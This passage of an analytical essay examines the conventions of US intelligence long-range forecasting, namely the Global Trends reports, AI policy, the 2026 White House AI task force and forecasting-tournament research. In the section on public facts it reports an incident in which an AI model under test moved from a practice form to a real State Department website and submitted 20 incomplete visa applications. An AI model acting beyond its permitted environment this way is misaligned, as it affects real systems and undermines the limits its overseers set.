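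(0.25 × 1.02²⁰) / (0.25 × 1.02²⁰ + 0.75 × 1.04²⁰) ≈ 18%

The country has become richer, and its government may have done nothing wrong. An analyst can report the fall from 25% to 18% as a fact about the world economy, and a President of either party can blame it on Asia's growth.

Saying which American policies were hastening the decline, or which party was more likely to reverse it, would have been a harder test of the convention. The 2030 edition instead asked what role the United States would play, which raises these matters but does not settle them. An author who treats American behaviour as an open question can write several scenarios about it without saying which is likely. Presenting the country as an uncertainty therefore keeps to the convention as much as it departs from it.

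### American companies and the pace of AI

For AI, the argument against the convention is that the leading developers are American and their pace depends on American companies, regulation and politics, which Global Trends could not assess. If this is true, the reports had to omit one of the main causes of the change they were supposed to anticipate.

The claim that the leading AI developers are American is plausible. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the six companies whose leaders signed a voluntary safety accord with the President in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All six are American. The list does not rank the world's laboratories, and a Chinese company was unlikely to be on it, but it does include the leading American firms.

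American companies may not keep control of the systems they develop, however. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from American companies. If it was, some of what happens to American AI falls within the legal definition of foreign intelligence, and analysts could cover it without coming close to breaking any of the four rules.

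The claim that the pace depends on regulation and politics needs more care. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to act on AI, described the balance of power in Congress after the November 2026 elections. Democrats had won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A strong AI law usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thought that 60 Senate votes were probably within reach but that an override would be very hard. He reported that 67% of Americans believed AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% believed it was advancing too slowly.

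To estimate the chance of a federal law that slows AI development, an analyst would have to predict how many Republicans will defy a Republican President. The convention discourages that kind of judgement, but if the law would slow development by several years, leaving it out would be a serious omission.

The omission mattered less in earlier editions. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, Congress had still not passed a law broadly regulating AI by October 2026. An author in 2012 or 2021 would therefore have lost little by ignoring Congress and asking only how far the companies' research might go in 20 years. The convention mostly hides legislation that might slow AI. Private companies do the research and investment that drive AI forward, and describing that work does not require an opinion about either party.

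The claim that Global Trends could not assess any of this is therefore too broad. Global Trends could describe the companies and their technology and explain how a given law would affect progress, as long as it didn't recommend the law or predict its passage.

An author can also get around most of the remaining difficulty by making a forecast conditional. Suppose the NIC had estimated a 40% chance of transformative AI within 20 years if the United States left development alone, and a 20% chance if it imposed strict limits. (These numbers are invented.) If *p* is the probability of strict limits, the overall chance is:

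0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p*

A reader who put the chance of strict limits at one in four would arrive at 35%, and one who put it at three in four would arrive at 25%. Even a reader certain of strict limits would arrive at 20%, which is more than enough to justify preparing. The NIC would have given a useful warning without predicting who would win an election.

Conditional forecasts work best over a short period, when the President can supply *p* from knowledge of the administration's own plans. A report that looks 20 years ahead spans five presidential elections, and no President knows what the winners will do. So one practical reason for the convention, that readers understand American plans better than analysts do, doesn't apply to most of the period that Global Trends covered. But intelligence analysts have no special ability to predict the election of 2040, and leaving it out would not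 make a report much worse.

### Public facts and civilian experts

Those who think the domestic rules did little harm can point out that reading a company's published research does not require spying on it. An author preparing the 2021 edition could have learned a great deal about AI from papers, product releases and company accounts. The limits on collection would barely have affected that work, so they cannot explain a failure to notice what the companies were announcing publicly.

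Public information can arrive late, though. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an AI model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. The department did not process any of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The public learned about the applications in October, after Anthropic had reported them to the government. A delay of a few months is unimportant in a 20-year forecast, but it could matter a good deal to an analyst looking for signs that a forecast is coming true. The episode also shows that a government can obtain private information without spying if companies volunteer it.

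Another defence of the convention is that civilian bodies can study American technology and usually know more about it, but in practice the division of labour is not very neat. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the intelligence community, joined two civilian agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. Evidently NSA officials can give technical advice to American companies without breaking any of the four rules.

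Advice on handling incidents is also very different from a forecast. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used to study the consequences of new technologies, but Congress closed it in 1995, two years before the NIC published the first Global Trends. No permanent successor had the same task, so it is unclear which civilian body was supposed to warn a President about transformative AI while the NIC kept to foreign affairs. Even a good civilian forecast would have needed someone to combine it with intelligence about other countries, which was Fuerth's concern.

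The NIC could instead do more of the work itself. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) proposed that the next Director of National Intelligence ask the NIC, among others, for net assessments of important technological trends. The project is a Washington non-profit that works on technological competition with China. A net assessment compares a country's position with its rivals', so the NIC would have to examine American companies, and probably American policy, to write one. The memo appeared in January 2025, seven months before the Director's office moved to abolish the Strategic Futures Group.

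### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took on AI policy in October 2026, when President Trump made him head of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI). DiMolfetta described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The President also wanted the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, none of which is normal work for an intelligence chief.

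Clayton's three vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report to the President on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which drew on media accounts of the charter, the report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking.

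The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its leaders commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. They put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for companies to report incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director took on a working group on the September accord. The participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

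Much of this work would be off limits to an analyst writing Global Trends. The task force exists to recommend policy, and studying excessive regulation means studying the effects of American policy. Before the work began, Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause in AI development, arguing in a September interview quoted by KUNR that other countries would carry on. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said after his appointment that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

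None of this necessarily breaks a law. The task force is not an intelligence agency, so its reports do not have to meet the definition of foreign intelligence or the standards in Directive 203. The 1947 ban on police powers applies to the CIA, not the Director's office. The companies would be reporting incidents to the government rather than being spied on, although the difference will shrink if reporting becomes compulsory. The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the Attorney General on its partnership with Clayton. The FBI's intelligence branch has long been part of the intelligence community, so cooperation between prosecutors and an intelligence chief has some precedent, though it may sound like what Congress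 feared in 1947.

The task force also kept some of the old separation. Its leaders asked the President's science advisers for the risk report, and there is no sign that they asked the NIC. This kept intelligence analysts out of a domestic policy study, but it did not guarantee that the study would be independent. David Sacks, who was AI czar before Clayton, co-chairs the science advisers and is also an outside participant in the task force.

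The President needed no new statute to put an intelligence chief in charge of domestic AI policy. This suggests that earlier administrations could have ordered a joint study of American and foreign AI, perhaps with the NIC writing only the foreign part, even though the convention stopped analysts from starting one on their own. The case is much weaker evidence about foresight, since the task force began work after a summer of incidents and has concentrated on how companies should report future ones.

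By early December the task force was working mainly through voluntary commitments. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* had reported in October that the task force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the accord's six signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The task force's report is due in the first half of February, though the charter allows an extension. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. A later President could dissolve the task force as easily as Trump created it.

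The best reason for the convention is the risk of partisan use, which is greater now that one person holds both jobs. Clayton's case against a pause depends on how other countries would respond to one. Whether China would slow down if the United States did is a question about a foreign government's intentions, and the NIC is better placed to answer it than any civilian body. An analyst who concluded that China would slow down would be following all four rules but contradicting the Director on the main question of his domestic policy.

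## Scenarios without probabilities

A forecast conditional on American policy still needs probabilities, and the scenarios in Global Trends had none. The 2021 edition described five versions of the world in 2040 without indicating how likely each was. No law or directive required the National Intelligence Council (NIC) to omit probabilities. There are reasonable arguments for omitting them, and most of the good evidence against doing so comes from forecasting questions about the next few months.

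### Likelihood and confidence

A forecast, unlike a scenario, gives a probability and a date, so readers can check it later. "China's economy stalls and its leaders turn inward" could open a scenario. "There is a 15% chance that China's economy will be smaller in 2035 than in 2030" is a forecast, though the 15% is invented.

Likelihood is the probability of an event, while confidence reflects how good a basis the analyst has for estimating it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a fair coin, for which most people would put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who suspects a coin is bent, but doesn't know which way, might also say 50%, but with low confidence.

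In Directive 203, ODNI lets analysts choose between two sets of words for likelihood, both tied to the same seven bands.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
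| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Neighbouring probability bands share a boundary, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of likelihood terms and forbids them from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

That ban followed years of confusion. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) traces much of it to the 2007 version of Directive 203, in which ODNI asked for confidence levels without defining them. Agencies set their own criteria, and senior readers struggled to work out what the levels meant. Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense, such as calling an invasion almost certain while admitting to low confidence in that judgement. The paper also describes a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages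 for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources. The agency ended the trial but went on stating some judgements as percentages or chances out of ten.

Analysts sometimes state their confidence in a judgement without stating its likelihood. The NIC's 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election explained the likelihood scale, but Friedman and colleagues found none of its terms in the key judgements. Readers learned that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence, and the National Security Agency moderate confidence, that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, but not how probable any of the three agencies thought this was.

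Under Directive 203, an Estimate is supposed to state likelihood. The directive also applies to Global Trends, and it lists likelihood among the factors analysts should address when they discuss possible futures. The National Intelligence Council's best defence is that a scenario serves a different purpose from an estimate. In the 2021 edition, the council wrote that its scenarios were "not intended to be predictions". The chapter that contains them, *Scenarios for 2040*, introduces them as "plausible, distinctive, and illustrative stories". Only "plausible" concerns likelihood, and it isn't on the directive's likelihood scale.

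### The case for leaving the numbers out

A useful scenario has a lot of detail, and every detail makes it less probable. Suppose a story has five independent elements, each with a 70% chance of coming true. The chance that all five do is:

0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8%

If a scenario has five independent elements, each with a 70% chance of happening, the whole scenario has only about a 17% chance. The figure is higher if the elements tend to occur together. For example, if the first has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has a 46% chance. It can never have more than a 70% chance, because it can't be more likely than any one of its elements. A busy official who sees "17%" beside a scenario may dismiss it, along with five developments that are each likely to occur.

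This is a good argument against assigning a probability to a whole scenario, but officials rarely need to know whether one will come true in full. They need to know the chance of the particular development that would hurt them, which may appear in several scenarios. Suppose the NIC had given each of the five 2040 scenarios a 10% chance, treated them as mutually exclusive, and left 50% for futures it had not described. Rivalry between the United States and China dominates three of the five, so a reader could put the chance of such a future at 30% or more.

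Another objection is that numbers suggest more precision than analysts have. Friedman and colleagues recount the NIC's 2007 explanation that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and a question from a leading textbook on intelligence about the difference between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance. The objection is even stronger for forecasts 20 years ahead, but it applies much more to "17%" than to "very unlikely", and Global Trends left out verbal probabilities as well as numerical ones. An author worried about false precision can also give a range, or state low confidence in a separate sentence.

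Readers may also plan only for the most likely scenario. If five scenarios have probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, an official who prepares only for the first has a 70% chance of having prepared for the wrong one. In 1983 a panel appointed by the Director of Central Intelligence reviewed estimates that had preceded historic surprises. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that the panel blamed the worst errors on forecasts of a single outcome that rested on the prevailing wisdom of the time. Scenarios counteract that habit by presenting several outcomes, but an official who gets five scenarios without probabilities may pick the most familiar one without knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

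Scenarios can also make up for a lack of imagination. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has criticised Global Trends, told The Washington Times that the 2015 edition recognised the growing threat from terrorists but did not show enough imagination. *The rise of the futurists*, an article on scenarios about AI and other new technologies, uses the term "possibilistic" thinking for focusing on an event's effects and setting aside its probability. The article finds that this approach avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities but is still open to many biases.

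One drawback of leaving out probabilities is that there is no penalty for false alarms. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, thought that anyone in the room would have produced much the same list of improbable events as the 2030 edition, which included pandemics, nuclear terrorism, solar storms and the collapse of the European Union. He pointed out that people who compile such lists stop caring how many of the events never happen. An author who had to give each event a probability would have to think about which ones deserved the space.

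### Horowitz and Tetlock's proposal

In September 2012, shortly before the 2030 edition came out, Horowitz and Tetlock proposed a different approach in the Foreign Policy article *Trending Upward*. Their main request, excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, was for "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" of possible futures.

Their examples show that some of the reports' predictions were easier to check than others. In the 1997 edition, the NIC predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which anyone could check and which came true. In a later edition, it predicted a multipolar world by 2025. To judge that prediction, people would first have to agree on how much power a country needs to count as a pole.

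Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance over 15 to 20 years, and thought the exercise was worthwhile partly because it brought officials together with outsiders who saw the world differently. They still argued for spending money on accuracy because the stakes were high. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), they said they would recommend that the NIC run experiments even if they were 80 or 90% confident that the reports could not be improved. Experiments that cost $5 million and have a one in ten chance of working would pay for themselves if better forecasts were worth more than $50 million, a small sum for a government that routinely makes decisions costing billions.

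Jon Western, who wrote the reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, liked the article overall but doubted several of its premises. He thought the world was becoming more complex, which might cancel out a small gain in accuracy. Governments also act on forecasts and so change the future that the forecasts describe, which makes accuracy a questionable measure of success. He wondered whether policymakers got much from Global Trends, since they already have their own ideas about the future. He worried that better numbers might give them an unfounded sense of accuracy and lead them to adopt unnecessary or harmful policies.

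His doubt that officials would act on better forecasts weakens the cost calculation the most. If there is only a one in ten chance that they would act on an improved forecast, the forecast has to be worth more than $500 million when they do. That is still possible, but the investment no longer seems clearly worth the money.

His point about governments changing the future applies more to scoring forecasts than to making them. If a government reads that a famine has a 30% chance of happening and prevents it, the forecaster will seem too pessimistic, even though the government needed the number. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what policy their estimate assumes. The NIC could test whether numbers make officials overconfident by giving some officials a scenario with a probability and others the same scenario without one, then comparing their plans.

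### When a reader needs the number

Suppose a government can prepare for a disaster at a cost of 1, in whatever unit it likes, and that preparing would avert a loss of 40. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected loss without preparation is 40*p*. Preparing pays when:

40*p* > 1, or *p* > 2.5%

The statement that the disaster "could happen" is true whether its probability is 1% or 20%. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.4, so the government should not spend money on preparing. At 20%, the expected loss is 8, and preparing is an excellent investment. An official who is told only that the disaster "could happen" can't tell which case applies.

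The probability terms in Directive 203 would help a good deal. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, which is entirely above the threshold, so an official who understood the scale would prepare. But the lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1 to 5% and includes the threshold. An official who assumed the middle of that band, 3%, would prepare, and would waste the money if the analyst had meant 1%. In practice, an official who reads "almost no chance" may well dismiss the scenario without considering the range.

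Officials rarely know costs and losses this well, and preparation rarely works perfectly. If it averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 5%. If the loss turns out to be 80, the threshold falls to 1.25%. A range of 5 to 15% would be enough to justify preparing in each case, so an analyst can be useful without being very precise. A finer estimate matters mainly for improbable dangers that would cause very large losses, which are the ones strategic warning most often concerns.

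Vague words can mislead at higher probabilities too. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves in 1961 that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. But they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report thought people would take that to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion.

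### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence on whether numbers improve forecasts comes from the intelligence community's own research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). From 2010 to 2015, it funded Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a competition in which research teams looked for the best ways to combine many people's predictions. Participants answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. IARPA asked about 100 to 150 such questions a year, according to Horowitz in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*.

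The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, won. It trained some forecasters for an hour, put some in teams, and each year picked out the top 2% as "superforecasters". When it combined predictions, it gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100%. The last step makes sense because if five analysts with separate evidence each give an event a 70% chance, their combined forecast should be much higher than 70%. Training also helped. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of over 100 books and articles, cites a study in which forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing without training and 41% more accurate with an hour of it.

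Friedman and colleagues used the project's data to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague language. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions and gave each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

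They then made the forecasts vaguer by rounding each one to the midpoint of its band. On the scale in Directive 203, a forecast of 72% falls in the "likely" band and becomes 67.5%. They also tried three equal bands, to imitate low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands, to imitate phrases such as "we judge", from which a reader learns only that the analyst thinks something is probably true. They averaged the results by question because multiple forecasts of the same event are not independent evidence.

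The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average.

| Forecasters | Seven bands (Directive 203) | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their error scores were very low to begin with, so a small added error is a large percentage increase. Their median losses were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%. Still, in every group, forecasts lost more information as the language became vaguer, and the best forecasters lost the most.

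Rounding to the seven bands makes most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. The study therefore supports using the words in Directive 203 more strongly than it supports replacing them with percentages. A scenario with no stated likelihood is vaguer than even the two-band version. If all the forecasts were rounded to a single band, each would become 50% and score 0.25, about 63% worse than the participants' average of 0.153. This is only a rough indication of the loss, because readers wouldn't assume that a strange scenario about 2040 had an even chance.

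The Brier score also gives little weight to the errors that matter most in the threshold example. If an event has a 1% chance but the analyst's wording conveys 3%, the government would spend money it should have kept, yet the expected score would worsen by only 0.0004, about a quarter of 1% of the average.

Ordinary forecasters' precision is also least reliable at low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded estimates below 15% or above 85% into seven equal bands, scores worsened by 3.4% on average but improved slightly at the median, apparently because some forecasters had been overconfident. Superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding on both the mean and the median. A precise estimate such as 2% is therefore more informative from someone with a good record than from someone whose record is unknown.

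Some practitioners think seven bands are already too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that very few of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official scale, and argues that four bands would be easier to use. A simpler scale might persuade more analysts to state a likelihood, but the article uses "unlikely" for anything below 30%, which would again put 1% and 20% in the same band.

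### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

IARPA and ODNI had also opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network in 2010. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts there, using points instead of money.

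Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports stated their forecasts in words, not numbers, so experienced analysts who did not take part in the market read the passages and supplied the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate.

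A commentary, *Too soon to tell (2019)*, questioned whether the study had established this. The five analysts who supplied the probabilities had stated their personal views beforehand. An analyst who had just settled on 80% may have read that figure into an ambiguous sentence, in which case the study partly measured the analysts' own views. The dispute supports stating likelihoods clearly, since nobody would have had to interpret the reports if they had included numerical probabilities.

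Popular accounts of this research often overstate its findings. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That claim is based on a comparison involving the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. The reviewers found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The tournaments are therefore much better evidence for combining numerical forecasts than for replacing analysts with talented amateurs.

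### Why the agencies didn't use the forecasts

The classified market had very little effect on intelligence reports. One official estimated that between 10 and 20 finished reports cited it over its whole life. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or the tournament, and sorted their answers under five possible obstacles:

| Obstacle | Interviewees who mentioned it |
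|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The percentages come from a question about how to make new forecasting schemes permanent, and one answer could count under several headings. The researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, so the results are the opinions of a small and probably sympathetic group and can't establish what caused the failure.

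The bureaucratic obstacles included a lack of ownership. The NIC at first took responsibility for bringing the market into regular analysis, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission, and the money ran out in 2020. The NIC, which wrote Global Trends, had therefore been in charge of a system for producing numerical probabilities and given it up. The 2021 edition of Global Trends appeared the year after the market closed.

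One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. That fear could also help explain the appeal of scenarios, because nobody can mark a scenario wrong if its authors never said how likely it was. However, the study didn't cover Global Trends, whose authors had respectable reasons for avoiding numbers. ODNI tells analysts in Directive 203 not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

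Another interviewee said that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true in the threshold example, since both figures are far above 2.5%. But it doesn't justify ignoring the difference between 1% and 5%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

Many interviewees thought a senior official could solve much of the problem by asking for the forecasts, because analysts would then have a reason to include them. Sixty percent approved of requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents thought analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

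### From 76 days to 20 years

The average forecast in the precision study came 76 days before its question closed, and a twenty-year forecast looks about 96 times as far ahead. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on the shortest-range questions, but they acknowledged that their data could not describe forecasts several years ahead.

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. According to Tetlock, superforecasters looking about 400 days ahead were as accurate as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead. In his earlier work, people found it very hard to beat chance on questions five years ahead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introducing Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, concluded that accurate long-term political forecasting is, "to a good approximation, impossible". Bobby W. similarly says, from inside the CIA, that analysts are good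 at extending trends, but that even the most experienced are guessing when they try to predict a break with the past or change over a long period.

The gains in accuracy from the tournaments therefore can't be assumed to extend to 2040. Officials also wouldn't find out in time whether a long-range forecaster was any good. Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 independent events a 3% chance of happening within 20 years. If the analyst is right, there is a 54% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each is 10%, there is still a 12% chance that none will. Even after two decades, the NIC could easily be unable to tell a good forecaster from one who had understated the danger by a factor of three.

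Some arguments for using probabilities don't depend on accuracy, though. "Could happen" is as ambiguous about 2040 as it is about next month. Numbers also help readers catch contradictions. Tetlock suggested checking whether forecasts of rare events are at least coherent, for instance whether someone gives a car accident the same chance in the next week as in the next year. If a report gave a development a 10% chance by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2040, the mistake would be obvious, but readers could easily miss it if the same forecasts were expressed in words.

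An official who declines to prepare is acting on a probability. In the threshold example, doing nothing makes sense only if the chance is below 2.5%. If the NIC offers no estimate, officials will rely on their own, which may come from a newspaper or a hunch. For a development with no precedent, the NIC's estimate might not be much better, but the NIC would at least have to explain where it came from, as outside forecasters have done for AI.

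The fp21 review found strong support for forecasting by trained people but hardly any evidence that scenarios and similar methods work, mainly because practitioners have shown little interest in testing them. Its publisher called this "a yellow light, not a red one". Scenarios may well help officials think more flexibly, but the NIC produced seven editions of Global Trends without good evidence that they had this effect.

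### Tying scenarios to early signs

A compromise would keep the long-range scenarios and attach short-range forecasts to them. Bobby W. warns that a list of scenarios without relative probabilities or signs to watch for only adds to policymakers' confusion. He quotes a 1969 CIA review, written 28 years before the first Global Trends, that recommended presenting a few possible futures, usually with some judgement of how likely each was. He suggests that analysts start from a future, work back to the conditions that could produce it, and regularly review the signs with policymakers. Tetlock likewise favoured early-warning signs that forecasters would update every year, and clusters of small, answerable questions that together bear on a large one.

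In one of the 2040 scenarios, globalisation has broken down into separate blocs. The NIC could have attached questions about whether trade between certain countries would fall by a given amount within three years, or whether a large economy would ban foreign payment systems. Forecasters have shown some skill over periods of about a year, and these questions would be closer to that range than a scenario set in 2040.

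To see how a sign could change a decision, suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening within 20 years. A certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing in the next three years if the disaster is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. When the sign appears, the probability of the disaster becomes:

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 10.9%

If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 0.9%. With a threshold of 2.5%, the government can wait at first and should prepare if the sign appears. Forecasters can also estimate the chance that the sign will appear, which is 11% here, and their estimates can be scored after three years.

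The weak point is the choice of signs. If this one had a 50% chance of appearing even when no disaster was coming, seeing it would raise the probability only from 2% to 2.4%, and the government still shouldn't prepare. Analysts have to judge how informative a sign is, and they have no past cases to check against if the disaster has never happened. A good record on the short questions wouldn't show that they had judged this correctly, only that they can predict whether a sign will appear.

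The scheme can also fail because of timing. Bobby W. thinks analysts can describe the conditions for an abrupt change but can't say when it will come. If preparation takes five years and the sign appears two years before the disaster, the warning comes too late. Somebody also has to keep asking the questions between editions, and the history of the classified market suggests that this job could easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

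The NIC would still need to estimate the long-range probability, because "could happen" describes both a 2% chance and a 0.2% chance. If the disaster in the example had started with a 0.2% chance instead of 2%, the same sign would have raised the chance to only 1.2%, and the government should not have spent the money.

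## Treating states, not technologies, as the cause of change

An official would have learned little about transformative AI from probabilities attached to the 2040 scenarios, because none of the five described it. This omission may be partly because the National Intelligence Council (NIC) looked to states for the causes of change and treated technology as something states use. The NIC did allow for other causes, since a famine and a protest movement change the world in one scenario of the 2021 edition, but it gave no single technology a comparable role.

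### Three roles for a technology

A driver is a force that a report treats as a cause of change, as opposed to something that other forces shape. Population ageing is a driver if an author uses it to explain why an economy slows down. A technology can be a driver too, but an author can also treat it as a tool in the rivalry between states, or mention it only as background. These invented sentences put AI in each role:

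- **Cause:** AI systems take over most office work within five years, and governments that rely on income tax run out of money.
- **Tool:** China and the United States both use AI to improve their missile defences, and neither gains a lasting advantage.
- **Background:** In 2040, when most people have an AI assistant, Russia and the European Union are still arguing about gas.

A reader can test whether a technology causes the change described in a sentence by altering the technology and checking whether the rest of the sentence still holds. If AI took 50 years to replace office workers, governments would have time to find other taxes, and the crisis might never come. Replacing AI with better radar in the sentence about missile defences would not change its point. Russia and the European Union would still have the same argument without the AI assistants.

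Whether a report treats AI as a cause of change or as a tool of states matters for early warning because it affects what readers ask next. Readers who think of AI as a cause will want to know how quickly it is improving, while those who think of it as a tool will want to know which of two countries is ahead. The second group could get that right every year without noticing that both countries were close to radically changing their own economies.

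### How the NIC built the 2021 edition

Technology was officially one of the four "structural forces" the NIC started from, along with demographics, the environment and economics. The technology chapter is 12 pages long, the same length as the chapters on the environment and economics.

In the edition's executive summary, the National Intelligence Council described these forces as "constructing the bounds of our future world". On the report's home page, *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, it called them "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". The Council then considered how people and governments might respond, which it thought much less certain, and used the most important uncertainties to write the scenarios.

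The National Intelligence Council based the scenarios on three questions:

- How severe will the coming global challenges be?
- How will states and other actors engage with the world?
- What will states prioritise?

None of these questions is about how fast a technology will advance. The one about global challenges could still have led the authors to AI, because they counted technological disruption among those challenges, along with climate change, disease and financial crises, but they chose to make other challenges severe.

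The National Intelligence Council also had reasons to treat the pace of technology as an open question. In the technology chapter, it wrote that timelines were uncertain and that it was hard to trace a path from basic science to a major application. A chart in the same chapter marks the arrival of human-level AI as unclear. The council did not make that uncertainty one of its scenario questions, probably because it had already put technology among the things it could project.

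The technology chapter also described technology as heavily dependent on states. According to the chapter, global competition was speeding up new technologies, and political, economic and social rivalries, especially those linked to China's rise, increasingly shaped the race for dominance. So even where technology was officially a cause, the chapter explained much of its development by politics.

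Adding a question about AI would have made it harder to cover the possible futures with a few scenarios. If each of the three questions had only two possible answers, there would be eight combinations, and the NIC wrote five scenarios. A fourth question would have raised the number of combinations to 16, and five scenarios would have covered less than a third of them. The NIC would have had to write more scenarios, drop a question or leave more combinations uncovered. Leaving AI out was reasonable if the NIC thought the pace of AI mattered less than the other three questions. Anyone who thought transformative AI had a substantial chance of arriving by 2040 would have found that judgment hard to accept.

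### What changes the world in the five scenarios

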